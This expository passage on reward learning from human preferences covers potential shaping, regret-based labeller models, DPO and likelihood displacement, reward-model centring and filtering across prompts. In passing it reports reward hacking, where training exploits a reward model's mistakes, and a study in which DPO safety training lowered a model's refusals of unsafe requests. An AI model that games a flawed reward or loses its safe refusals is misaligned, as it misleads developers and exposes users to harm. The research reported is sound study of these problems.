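The second row requires equal potentials at all starting states because shaping changes a trajectory's return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which cancels between two trajectories only if their starting states have the same potential. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that when two distributions of trajectories have different distributions of starting states, some potential reverses their order. If labellers only compare trajectories from the same starting state, each starting state can have any potential, and $-\Phi(s_0)$ plays the same role as the prompt offset.

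Comparing whole trajectories can reveal a constant added to every step's reward, which has no effect on comparisons between clips of equal length. Without discounting, a van that reaches the depot in three smooth steps has a return of −3 and one that takes five has a return of −5, so labellers prefer the shorter trip 88.1% of the time. If each smooth step had a reward of 1 instead of −1, they would prefer the longer trip 88.1% of the time.

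Noiseless comparisons between clips narrow down the reward more in some tasks than in others. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 1 and $1+\gamma$. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second once, so a labeller is indifferent, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In another example, the agent gets one positive reward and then only zeros, and the labeller would make the same choices whatever the size of that reward.

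Comparisons between gambles remove this dependence on chance ties, because they again determine the returns up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. For whole trajectories, adding a constant to every return is the same as potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state.

### Comparing something with nothing

The first row of the table seems to contradict the proof that comparisons can't determine the level of the scores. According to this result, noisy comparisons of clips reveal the exact reward for every possible step, including any constant. The proof relies on an unusual question, which asks the labeller to compare a single step with an empty clip. The empty clip has a return of 0, so if the labeller prefers the step with probability $P$, and $\beta$ is the labeller's consistency,

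$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a labeller who prefers a smooth step to nothing 26.9% of the time reveals a reward of −1 for that step. If the rate were 73.1%, the reward would be 1.

Comparing clips of different lengths can also distinguish rewards that differ by a constant per step, even without an empty clip. A clip of one smooth step has a return of −1 and a clip of two has −2, so the labeller should prefer the shorter clip. If each smooth step were worth 1, the labeller should prefer the longer one. The constant doesn't cancel because it is added once to the shorter clip and twice to the longer one.

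The model supplies the missing level by assuming that absent steps are worth exactly zero, so the contradiction is only apparent. People may not judge clips this way. A labeller shown one second of driving and two seconds of the same driving might ask which clip shows better driving. If the labeller compares averages per second, the constant cancels again. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when clip length is limited.

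Knox and colleagues use a less artificial version of the same idea. They set the reward to zero after a task ends and include clips that continue past that point. A three-step clip might show the van arriving after two steps, followed by one step in which nothing happens. If the other clip shows three steps of driving, a constant added to the reward for each driving step no longer cancels. They call this fix imperfect because labellers may not value the time after the task at zero. For example, a labeller might assume the van is now free to make another delivery.

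### When the environment changes

A reward function can be good enough for the environment where people gave their judgements but fail in another. Suppose a robot that tries to cross a bridge succeeds 90% of the time and falls otherwise. The true rewards are 2 for crossing and −8 for falling, which average 1. Rewards of 0 for crossing and 10 for falling also average 1, so both sets of rewards give every policy the same expected return. But if rain raises the chance of a fall to 50%, the average is −3 under the true rewards and 5 under the second set, so a robot using the second set might try to cross when it should stay away.

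Suppose the data determine only the average reward for each action, and the probabilities of an action's outcomes then change. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any number we choose, some reward function fits the original data perfectly and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. A reward function that fits the data can therefore be wrong by any amount after the change. The result applies to many methods that learn from demonstrations, but it requires the reward to depend on what happens after the action. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, changing the probabilities of the outcomes doesn't change the action's average reward.

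Noisy comparisons of trajectories avoid this problem, because labellers see crossings and falls separately and can say which they prefer. But the table shows that these comparisons don't constrain the rewards for steps the agent could never reach. If a new environment makes such steps reachable, the rewards learned for them depend on how the network generalised.

### Judging results or judging decisions

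All these results about comparisons assume that labellers add up the rewards in each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. The scrape has a negative reward and the crash hasn't happened yet, so the first clip has the higher partial return. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

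Their alternative uses regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ under optimal behaviour, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ first and then behaving optimally. The regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

An optimal action adds nothing to this sum, and any other action adds a positive amount. The probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is $\sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)$. When transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, a clip's regret is the best return available from its start, minus the sum of the clip's own return and the best return still available from its end.

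Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −100. The first car starts safe, with a best available return of 0, and ends in a position where it will lose 100, so its regret is 100. The second car could not have avoided the scrape, so its regret is 0. A labeller who judges by partial return would prefer the first clip 73.1% of the time, while one who judges by regret would almost always prefer the second.

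Comparisons based on regret also reveal the constant added to each step's reward. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, two steps towards the goal have no regret. Two steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Labellers should therefore prefer the first clip 98.2% of the time. If the reward were +1 per step instead, with discounting, a clip would have regret only if it reached the goal, so the predicted rate would be 50% when neither clip did.

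### What partial return misses and regret recovers

Knox and colleagues describe three settings in which labels based on partial return can fail to determine the optimal policies, even with unlimited data. In one, illustrated by the van example, the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts, and the labels don't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step.

The coding agent example showed why the order of outcomes isn't enough when chance is involved. Comparisons of short clips can also fail to determine which full route is better, even without chance and with labellers who never err. Suppose the van can finish through a toll gate, with a reward of -3, or by a detour of two steps. If each detour step has a reward of -1, the detour is better, and if each has a reward of -2, the toll gate is. Labellers who see one step at a time prefer a detour step to the toll gate in both cases.

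Noise may not help if the rewards are very large. Knox and colleagues simulated ten tasks in which a risky square gave a reward of either 1,000 or −50, with equal chances, and a safe one gave 50. Learning from partial return never produced near-optimal behaviour, even with noisy labels, while learning from regret always did. When rewards differ by hundreds, a Bradley–Terry labeller almost never errs, so the labels probably showed little more than how the sequences ranked.

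Finally, comparisons of single-step clips can't reveal the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose an agent can take 5 now or wait one step for 10. If $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting is worth 9, and if $\gamma = 0.4$, it is worth 4. These comparisons can show that the second reward is larger, but not whether the agent should wait for it.

Regret-based labels determine the optimal policies in all three settings, whether or not the labels are noisy. Clips with zero regret beat all the others, and together they contain every optimal action and no others. Any reward function that reproduces the comparisons must rank the same clips highest, so it has the same optimal policies. This theorem assumes that labellers compare every possible pair of clips of a given length and that the algorithm can calculate regret exactly.

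This is weaker identifiability than in the earlier sections, because it recovers the best behaviour but not the rewards. It also brings back the problem with the bridge. Regret depends on an action's expected return, not its actual outcome, so rightly trying to cross has zero regret even if the robot falls. Labels based on regret therefore can't distinguish the true rewards from the ones that give 10 for a fall, and the reward learned from them may fail when it rains.

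### Which model fits people better?

Knox and colleagues tested both models against human preferences, using a delivery game in which a van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep costs 50. Participants learned these values, played practice rounds and then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

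They scored each model by its average loss in predicting the choices, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, so the models typically gave the observed choice a probability of about 54% and 57% respectively. Regret was clearly better, but neither model predicted individual choices well, perhaps partly because people were inconsistent. In a separate analysis that held the difference in partial return fixed, people still tended to prefer clips in which the van's prospects improved.

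When the data contained no clips that ended early, the reward learned from these preferences scored 0.999 with the regret model and −12.7 with partial return, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1. With those clips included, both models learned nearly optimal behaviour from the full dataset, even though partial return described the participants less accurately. Regret did so more reliably from small samples. Partial return's low score therefore came mainly from the undetermined constant, which the added clips fixed.

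Regret is also harder to use in practice, because calculating it for a clip requires finding the best behaviour under each candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues approximated this with a set of policies prepared in advance, which is harder to do in complex tasks. When they tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps, they found no statistically significant difference between the two models.

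In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught ten participants to compare clips by partial return. The participants' choices then fitted that model better than those of an untrained group, but the reward learned from those choices was worse. The paper attributes this to the undetermined constant, which would mean the participants had learned to leave out information that untrained people provide. In another experiment, however, showing people each clip's partial return improved the learned rewards.

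A smaller change was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect in the same game, perhaps because people's choices were already close to the regret model. In a related experiment, the regret model fitted untrained participants' choices better than the partial return model fitted the choices of participants trained in partial return. With only nine or ten people in each group, these experiments can't measure small effects precisely.

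### Can labellers recognise the best behaviour?

The regret model assumes that people can tell optimal behaviour from mistakes, which is doubtful when the task is difficult. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and deliberately chose a game in which the best route was hard to see from most squares. Regret still predicted choices better than partial return, but the participants knew the rules and the value of everything on the map. Someone who compares two ways of controlling a power station, or two long attempts to repair a program, may not know what optimal behaviour would look like.

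Even an expert might not judge an agent by the best possible behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is best for a perfect driver, but if labellers prefer it for that reason, a trained agent that drives imperfectly may go over the edge. The paper's model replaces optimal behaviour in the regret formula with whatever the labeller believes the agent will do. In an accompanying human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

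The labeller's beliefs about the driver add another unknown. Suppose the cliff road saves ten minutes and a fall lowers the reward by 1,000. A labeller who values a minute at 1 and thinks the chance of a fall is 0.1% values the cliff road $10 - 1 = 9$ more than the other road. A labeller who values a minute at 1.9 and thinks the chance is 1% also values it $19 - 10 = 9$ more. Both would choose the cliff road equally often, so we can't tell from their choices how much either values time unless we know what they believe about the driver.

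*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) raises a similar objection to regret and proposes a model between the two. In this model, the labeller adds the rewards in the clip to a rough estimate of the reward the agent would get afterwards if it kept behaving as it does now. This handles the car example, because a viewer doesn't need to know the best way to drive to see that the first car is about to crash. Unlike regret, the model doesn't subtract the highest total reward possible from the starting position, so a badly driven car can win the comparison because it started in a better position.

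Comparing complete attempts at a task avoids much of this dispute. If two attempts begin in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no chance, partial return and regret predict the same choices. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses full trajectories in its experiments partly because partial return poorly describes how people judge short clips. However, a single label then covers every action in the attempt, which makes it harder to learn which actions led to the preference.

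## When does the missing constant make no difference to training?

A constant added to every step's reward could keep the van driving for ever, because the van's choices determined how many times it received the constant. A language model usually gets one reward for a whole answer. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score, and the episode ends. A constant added to that score is received exactly once, whatever the model writes. If the reward model scored every word instead, the model would receive the constant more times for a longer answer, so the constant could keep it writing just as it could keep the van driving.

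### The penalised objective

In the last step of RLHF, developers maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is usually the model they started from. For a prompt $x$, the best possible model gives answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\tau}$$

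Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by the exponential of its reward over the penalty weight $\tau$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the solution, we can use the formula to rewrite the objective for one prompt as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \tau \log Z(x) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

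The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model being trained, and the second is zero if the model equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

A prompt offset $c(x)$ multiplies every numerator by $e^{c(x)/\tau}$ and multiplies $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so it cancels. Suppose the reference model gives two answers, A and B, with equal probability:

| Rewards for A and B | Penalty weight $\tau$ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
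|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 101 and 100 | 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% |

Adding 100 to every reward does not change the result of training. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty weight $\tau$, so doubling both leaves the result unchanged. A developer who tunes $\tau$ by trial and error therefore compensates for the unknown scale of the rewards without measuring it.

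The offset would cancel even if the penalty took some other form. Because the model's probabilities add up to one, the offset raises the expected reward by $c(x)$ whatever the model does, so it doesn't change how models compare. The training objective for one version of InstructGPT also included a term that rewarded predicting ordinary text from its original training data. That term changes the solution, but the offset still cancels.

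The argument holds only if the offset is the same for every answer to the prompt and no part of the training procedure compares scores across prompts, as some data filters do.

### Choosing and averaging within a prompt

In best-of-$n$ sampling, a developer has the language model generate $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are 3, 1 and 0, the developer keeps the first answer, and would still keep it if we added 50 to all three scores. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter either.

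The unit of the rewards doesn't affect how far best-of-$n$ moves the model either. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) cites an upper limit of $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$ on the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. For $n = 16$ the limit is 1.84, whatever the rewards are. But the ranking can still be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models from different pretraining runs and found them about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, yet two of them would choose different answers out of 16 more than half the time.

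Another group of methods samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts their mean reward from each one. Rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1 have a mean of 1, so they become 2, 0, 0 and −2. Adding 50 to each reward also raises the mean by 50, so the differences stay the same. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) lists two methods of this kind, GRPO and RLOO, among those that save memory by not using a separate network to predict rewards. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale as well. RLOO compares each answer with the mean of the others, and the offset cancels there too.

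Subtracting a mean matters because an offset can make training much slower even though it doesn't change the best model. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each sampled answer gives an update equal to its reward multiplied by the direction that makes it more likely. Suppose again that answers A and B are equally likely, and that training can adjust only the log-odds of A over B. The direction is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With rewards of 1 and 0, sampling A gives an update of 0.5 and sampling B gives 0, for an average of 0.25. With rewards of 101 and 100, the updates are 50.5 and −50. Their average is still 0.25, but estimating it equally precisely would take about 40,000 times as many samples. If we subtract the mean reward first, both answers give an update of exactly 0.25.

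InstructGPT used an algorithm called PPO, which does rely on a separate network to predict the reward the model can expect. PPO compares each answer's reward with that prediction. The InstructGPT team started this network from the reward model's weights, so its first predictions presumably contained much the same offsets as the rewards.

### A training method built on the cancellation

Direct preference optimization (DPO) exploits the cancellation to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the solution above and solve it for the reward:

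$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ exactly for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. However, it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two rewards. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives DPO's loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

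The language model now also serves as a reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is $\tau$ times the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since the start of training.

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt. They show that equivalent reward functions produce the same choice probabilities (Lemma 1) and lead to the same best model under the penalised objective (Lemma 2). Comparisons therefore can't determine the offset, but the offset doesn't affect which model is best under that objective.

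DPO can only represent rewards of the form $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which might seem to restrict what it can learn. Theorem 1 shows that, under mild assumptions, every class contains a reward function of this form. It is the member of the class that satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau} = 1$$

or in other words, the one for which $Z(x) = 1$. With two equally likely answers, rewards of 1 and 0 and $\tau = 1$, $Z$ is 1.86 and its logarithm is 0.62. Subtracting this from both rewards gives 0.38 and −0.62. Starting from 101 and 100 would give the same two numbers.

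Under this rule, an implicit reward of zero means that the trained model gives the answer as often as the reference model does. Zero does not separate good answers from bad ones. If every answer to a prompt is bad, the least bad ones can still have positive rewards, because training has made them more likely.

In the paper's experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

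### Both probabilities can fall

Theorem 1 concerns reward functions that score every possible answer to a prompt, but most datasets compare only two answers per prompt. These comparisons constrain the difference between those two answers' rewards, but not how the two compare with everything else the model could write. If we add a constant to the rewards of only the two compared answers, the loss stays the same, but the best model changes because the constant doesn't apply to every answer.

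Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 10% each, and other answers share the remaining 80%. Labellers prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and $\tau = 1$, so DPO's loss is lowest when A is 2.72 times as likely as B. All of these models achieve that:

| Model | A | B | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 5.4% | 80% |
| 2 | 59.9% | 22.1% | 18% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 98% |

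In the third model, the preferred answer has become much rarer than it was before training.

Direct preference optimization can reduce the loss while making the preferred answers less likely. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, as it trained on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the preferred answers and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones. The loss improved because the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6, but a typical preferred answer became more than $10^{26}$ times less likely. Developers normally make far fewer than a thousand passes, but the average log-probability of the preferred answers had already fallen by 33 by the hundredth.

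With one label per pair, a wider gap always fits better, and the easiest way to widen it is often to lower the rejected answer's probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss approaches its minimum as that probability goes to zero, whatever happens to the preferred answer. If both answers start at 10%, raising the preferred one to 100% widens the gap by 2.3, while lowering the rejected one to 0.01% widens it by 6.9, and lowering it further can widen the gap without limit.

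That explains how the loss can improve while the preferred answer's probability falls, but not why it falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call the fall "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and trace it to pairs of similar answers. They trained models on a single prompt asking whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

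Their explanation resembles the way shared features drop out of a comparison. A language model has a vector for each word, and it makes a word more likely by moving its internal state towards that word's vector. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state along the difference between the two vectors. Whatever the vectors share, presumably including much of their negative meaning, cancels out, so the training may make an unrelated word more likely, or even one with the opposite meaning.

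The effect can make training do the opposite of what was intended. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations in the model prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards making the preferred answer more likely.

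The lost probability doesn't always go to harmful answers. Razin and colleagues count displacement as benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that prolonged DPO training concentrates probability on whichever answer the model already considered most likely. Whether that is good or bad depends on the starting model, because the comparisons contain no judgement of that answer.

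### Fixing the level by rule

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that DPO's loss follows from more than one objective. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from an objective with a penalty that covers every possible answer, but the same loss follows when the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Under this narrower penalty, the best model gives each compared answer at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. With only two compared answers per prompt, this condition will usually hold. Their alternative loss, SquaredPO, replaces the KL penalty with one that is lowest at the reference probability. It reduced the displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard tests.

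*C2-DPO* (2025) offers a more direct remedy by adding a constraint that stops the two answers' probabilities from moving in the same direction. In its simplest form, the constraint keeps their sum at its reference value. That sum is 20% in the example with A and B, so only the first model in the table satisfies the constraint.

The constraint prevents the collapse, but the comparisons don't support the level it sets over any other. A developer would want the total for A and B to fall if both are poor answers and rise if both are excellent, but labellers who only choose between A and B give the same labels in either case.

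*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls the underlying problem "likelihood underdetermination". Its method approximates a penalty that covers all answers, which pulls the model back towards the reference model wherever there are no labels. This default doesn't come from preference data, but it seems sensible because the reference model is the best available guide to answers that nobody compared.

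### Several best fits, and an alternative

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, turn these observations into a general objection to DPO. DPO is supposed to find the model that solves the penalised objective, which requires the model's implicit reward to equal the true reward plus a single constant for all answers to the prompt. But Hong and colleagues state that if any possible answer never appears in a comparison, DPO's loss has either no minimiser or more than one. Some answer is always missing, because the number of possible texts is unlimited. For example, the three models in the table all minimise the loss, but at most one of them can solve the penalised objective.

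This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which shows that DPO can represent the right model, not that a given dataset will lead to it.

Hong and colleagues propose to replace the Bradley–Terry model with an energy-based model, a type that gives each item a probability proportional to the exponential of a score. Here, it gives the probability that people prefer an answer to all other possible answers at once:

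$$P(y \text{ preferred to all others}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

The denominator includes every possible answer, so raising only the scores of A and B would change the probabilities. The ideal fit therefore leaves only one constant per prompt undetermined, and DPO's form of the reward fixes it.

Nobody can compute this sum either, so the training loss, called EPA, approximates it. EPA contrasts each preferred answer with the rejected one and with some answers to unrelated prompts, which it treats as additional losers. Without the unrelated answers, it is identical to DPO. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on pairs from UltraFeedback won 19.2% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo with EPA and 17.4% with DPO, after a correction for length. Adding a fixed margin to each loss raised these rates to 23.0% and 22.3%, so most of EPA's advantage disappears once both losses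 include this known improvement.

The uniqueness guarantee applies to the ideal model, which requires data on how often people prefer an answer to every other text. To supply some of this data, EPA adds new comparisons to the ordinary ones by assuming that a relevant answer beats an irrelevant one. That assumption is safe, and the new comparisons link the compared answers to others in the comparison graph. But they only discourage the model from moving probability to irrelevant text. They don't determine how it should treat plausible answers that nobody has judged, such as "Yes" in the experiment with "No" and "Never".

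### How developers set the zero point

Developers who train a separate reward model usually set the average level of its scores before reinforcement learning. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and shifted the reward model's outputs so that summaries written by the original posters scored 0 on average. The InstructGPT team added a bias to the reward model so that answers written by labellers scored 0 on average, explaining that shifts in reward do not affect the loss.

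Rafailov and colleagues say that earlier work made rewards average zero "for all $x$", meaning for each prompt separately. The summarisation and InstructGPT papers instead describe setting one average for the whole dataset. If the human-written answer scores 10 for one prompt and −10 for another, the average is already zero, so the shift leaves a difference of 20 between the two prompts. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings of four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Those rankings leave about 33,000 offsets undetermined, one for each prompt, and a single bias can set only their average.

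This is good enough for the penalised objective because none of the offsets affects which model is best. Centring the scores mainly helps with the noisy updates described earlier. It doesn't make zero a pass mark, because a score near zero represents the standard of the Reddit authors' summaries. Labellers preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' smaller trained model to those summaries 61% of the time.

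Eisenstein and colleagues needed more than a single shift, because they wanted to combine the scores of several reward models for the same answer. They added a penalty to the training of each reward model, proportional to

$$\big(r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l)\big)^2$$

The penalty is smallest when the two scores in a pair add up to zero. A pair with a gap of 1 then gets scores of 0.5 and −0.5, whatever the prompt. The paper's formula adds the penalty to a quantity to be maximised, which would push the sums away from zero. The text describes pulling them towards zero, so the plus sign must be a misprint.

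Unlike the single shift, this penalty sets an offset for each training prompt. Like the penalty on squared scores described earlier, it implies that every pair of responses has the same average quality, which is certainly false. That doesn't matter for Eisenstein and colleagues' purpose, because they only needed the reward models to share a convention. On new prompts, the models' offsets still depend on how each network generalises.

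### When offsets matter within a single prompt

Training tends to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so developers sometimes train several reward models and combine their scores. Taking the minimum is a cautious choice, because an answer then has to score well on every model. The offsets matter here even if all the answers are to the same prompt, because each reward model has its own.

Suppose one reward model gives A and B scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 2. Adding a constant to the first model's scores doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons, but it changes which answer has the higher minimum:

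| First model (A, B) | Second model (A, B) | Minimum for A | Minimum for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 6, 5 | 0, 2 | 0 | 2 | B |
| −4, −5 | 0, 2 | −4 | −5 | A |

If we add 5 to the first model's scores, they are too high to be the minimum, so the second model's scores alone determine the winner. If we subtract 5 instead, the first model's scores alone determine it. Adding the same number to both models' scores doesn't change the winner, because only the difference between their offsets matters.

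Eisenstein and colleagues make this point about the minimum and the median, calling both meaningless if the models have different offsets. It also applies to another rule they tested, the mean of the models' scores minus their standard deviation. With two models and the population formula for standard deviation, that rule gives exactly the minimum. Offsets don't change which answer has the higher plain mean, because adding 5 to one model's scores raises the mean by 2.5 for both answers. In the example, B wins by 0.5 whatever the offsets. But the result does depend on each model's scale. If we multiply the first model's scores by 10, the means are 5 for A and 1 for B, so A wins.

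For the task of writing summaries consistent with their sources, Eisenstein and colleagues used models trained on labels for single examples, each recording whether one text followed from another. These models needed no centring, because such labels determine the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them. Overall, taking the minimum did worse in their experiments than the other ways of combining scores.

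Centring the scores makes the minimum across reward models definite, but the winner can depend on the centring convention. If each model's scores for A and B must add up to zero, the first model scores A at 0.5 and B at −0.5, and the second scores A at −1 and B at 1. The minimum is −1 for A and −0.5 for B, so B wins. If we instead set A's score to zero in both models, perhaps because A is the starting model's answer, B scores −1 and 2. B's minimum is then −1 and A's is 0, so A wins. Under this convention, B can replace A only if every reward model scores B higher than A.

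## What goes wrong when scores are compared across prompts?

The prompt offset cancels when a developer compares reward model scores for answers to the same prompt. Developers also compare scores across prompts, where each score includes an offset that the preference comparisons didn't determine.

### Uses that need a common level

Four common uses depend on the offsets:

- Filtering a dataset: a developer scores a large pool of answers and trains only on the highest-scoring ones.
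- Applying a fixed threshold: a product shows an answer only if its score is "good enough".
- Choosing which prompts need work: a team collects more data for the prompts whose answers score lowest on average.
- Some kinds of routing: a service tries a cheap model first and passes the request to an expensive one if the answer scores too low.

Suppose people would rate the Ramaphosa answer 4 and the Zuma answer 0, and would rate two birthday poems 3 and 2. A developer wants to keep the best two of these four answers, and has three reward models to choose from:

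| Reward model | Ramaphosa | Zuma | Better poem | Weaker poem | Answers kept | Their mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Ramaphosa, better poem | 3.5 |
| Second | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Ramaphosa, Zuma | 2 |
| Third | 4 | 0 | 8 | 7 | Both poems | 2.5 |

All three models rank the answers to each prompt correctly, with the same gaps between scores and therefore the same Bradley–Terry loss. But a fixed threshold of 2.5 would let the wrong answer, Zuma, through under the second model only, and would drop the best answer under the third. Which prompt seems to need work also depends on the model. The president prompt has the lower average score under the first model (2 against 2.5), while the poem prompt has the lower average under the second (2.5 against 7).

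A benchmark that only checks how a model ranks answers to the same prompt would give all three models full marks.

### Testing the selection itself

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proposes testing reward models on the answers they select. The test puts the answers to many prompts into one pool, keeps the 30% that the reward model scores highest, and averages the human ratings of those answers. The main pool comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which one annotator rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. This pool has four answers to each of 378 prompts, so the test keeps 454 of 1,512 answers.

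Random selection would keep answers with a mean rating of 2.83, and sorting by the ratings themselves would raise the mean to 3.73. Sorting with each of six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave means between 3.20 and 3.33, so the models achieved roughly half of the possible improvement.

To explain the rest of the shortfall, the researchers kept each model's ranking within every prompt and calculated the best number of answers to take from each prompt. Using those numbers would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings too would have added only another 0.035 to 0.055. Almost all of the shortfall therefore came from taking too many answers from some prompts and too few from others. No real method could recover all of the shortfall, because the calculation uses the ratings with hindsight, including one annotator's random errors.

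### Teaching a model the right level

If the level matters this much, training a model on it should help. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with small models trained on ratings. Let $e_j$ be the model's score for answer $j$ minus its rating, and let $\bar{e}$ be the mean of these errors over a prompt's $n$ answers. The squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + \bar{e}^2$$

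The first part measures errors in the gaps, and the second measures the error in the prompt's level. If two answers have ratings of 4 and 2 and the model gives them 3 and 0, the total is 2.5. The error in the gap accounts for 0.25 and the error in the level for 2.25.

One version of the model trained on both parts, with the correct mean rating for each prompt. Another omitted the second part, which left its offsets as free as those of a Bradley–Terry model. For a third version, the researchers shuffled the mean ratings between prompts, so that it learned a level but the wrong one. They trained each version five times on answers to 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and tested it on 1,123 others. With 1.7 billion parameters, the results were:

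| Training | Mean rating of kept answers | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct means | 3.35 | 0.753 |
| Shuffled means | 3.23 | 0.747 |
| Omitted means | 3.23 | 0.761 |

The correct-mean model selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than the omitted-mean model did (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), which is about an eighth of the distance between random and perfect selection. But the omitted-mean model was better at ranking answers to the same prompt, so a developer who used a standard benchmark to choose between the two would pick the worse one for filtering. Among models with 0.6 billion parameters, the correct-mean model's advantage in selection was 0.095 points. The correct-mean model beat both alternatives in every matched run at both sizes.

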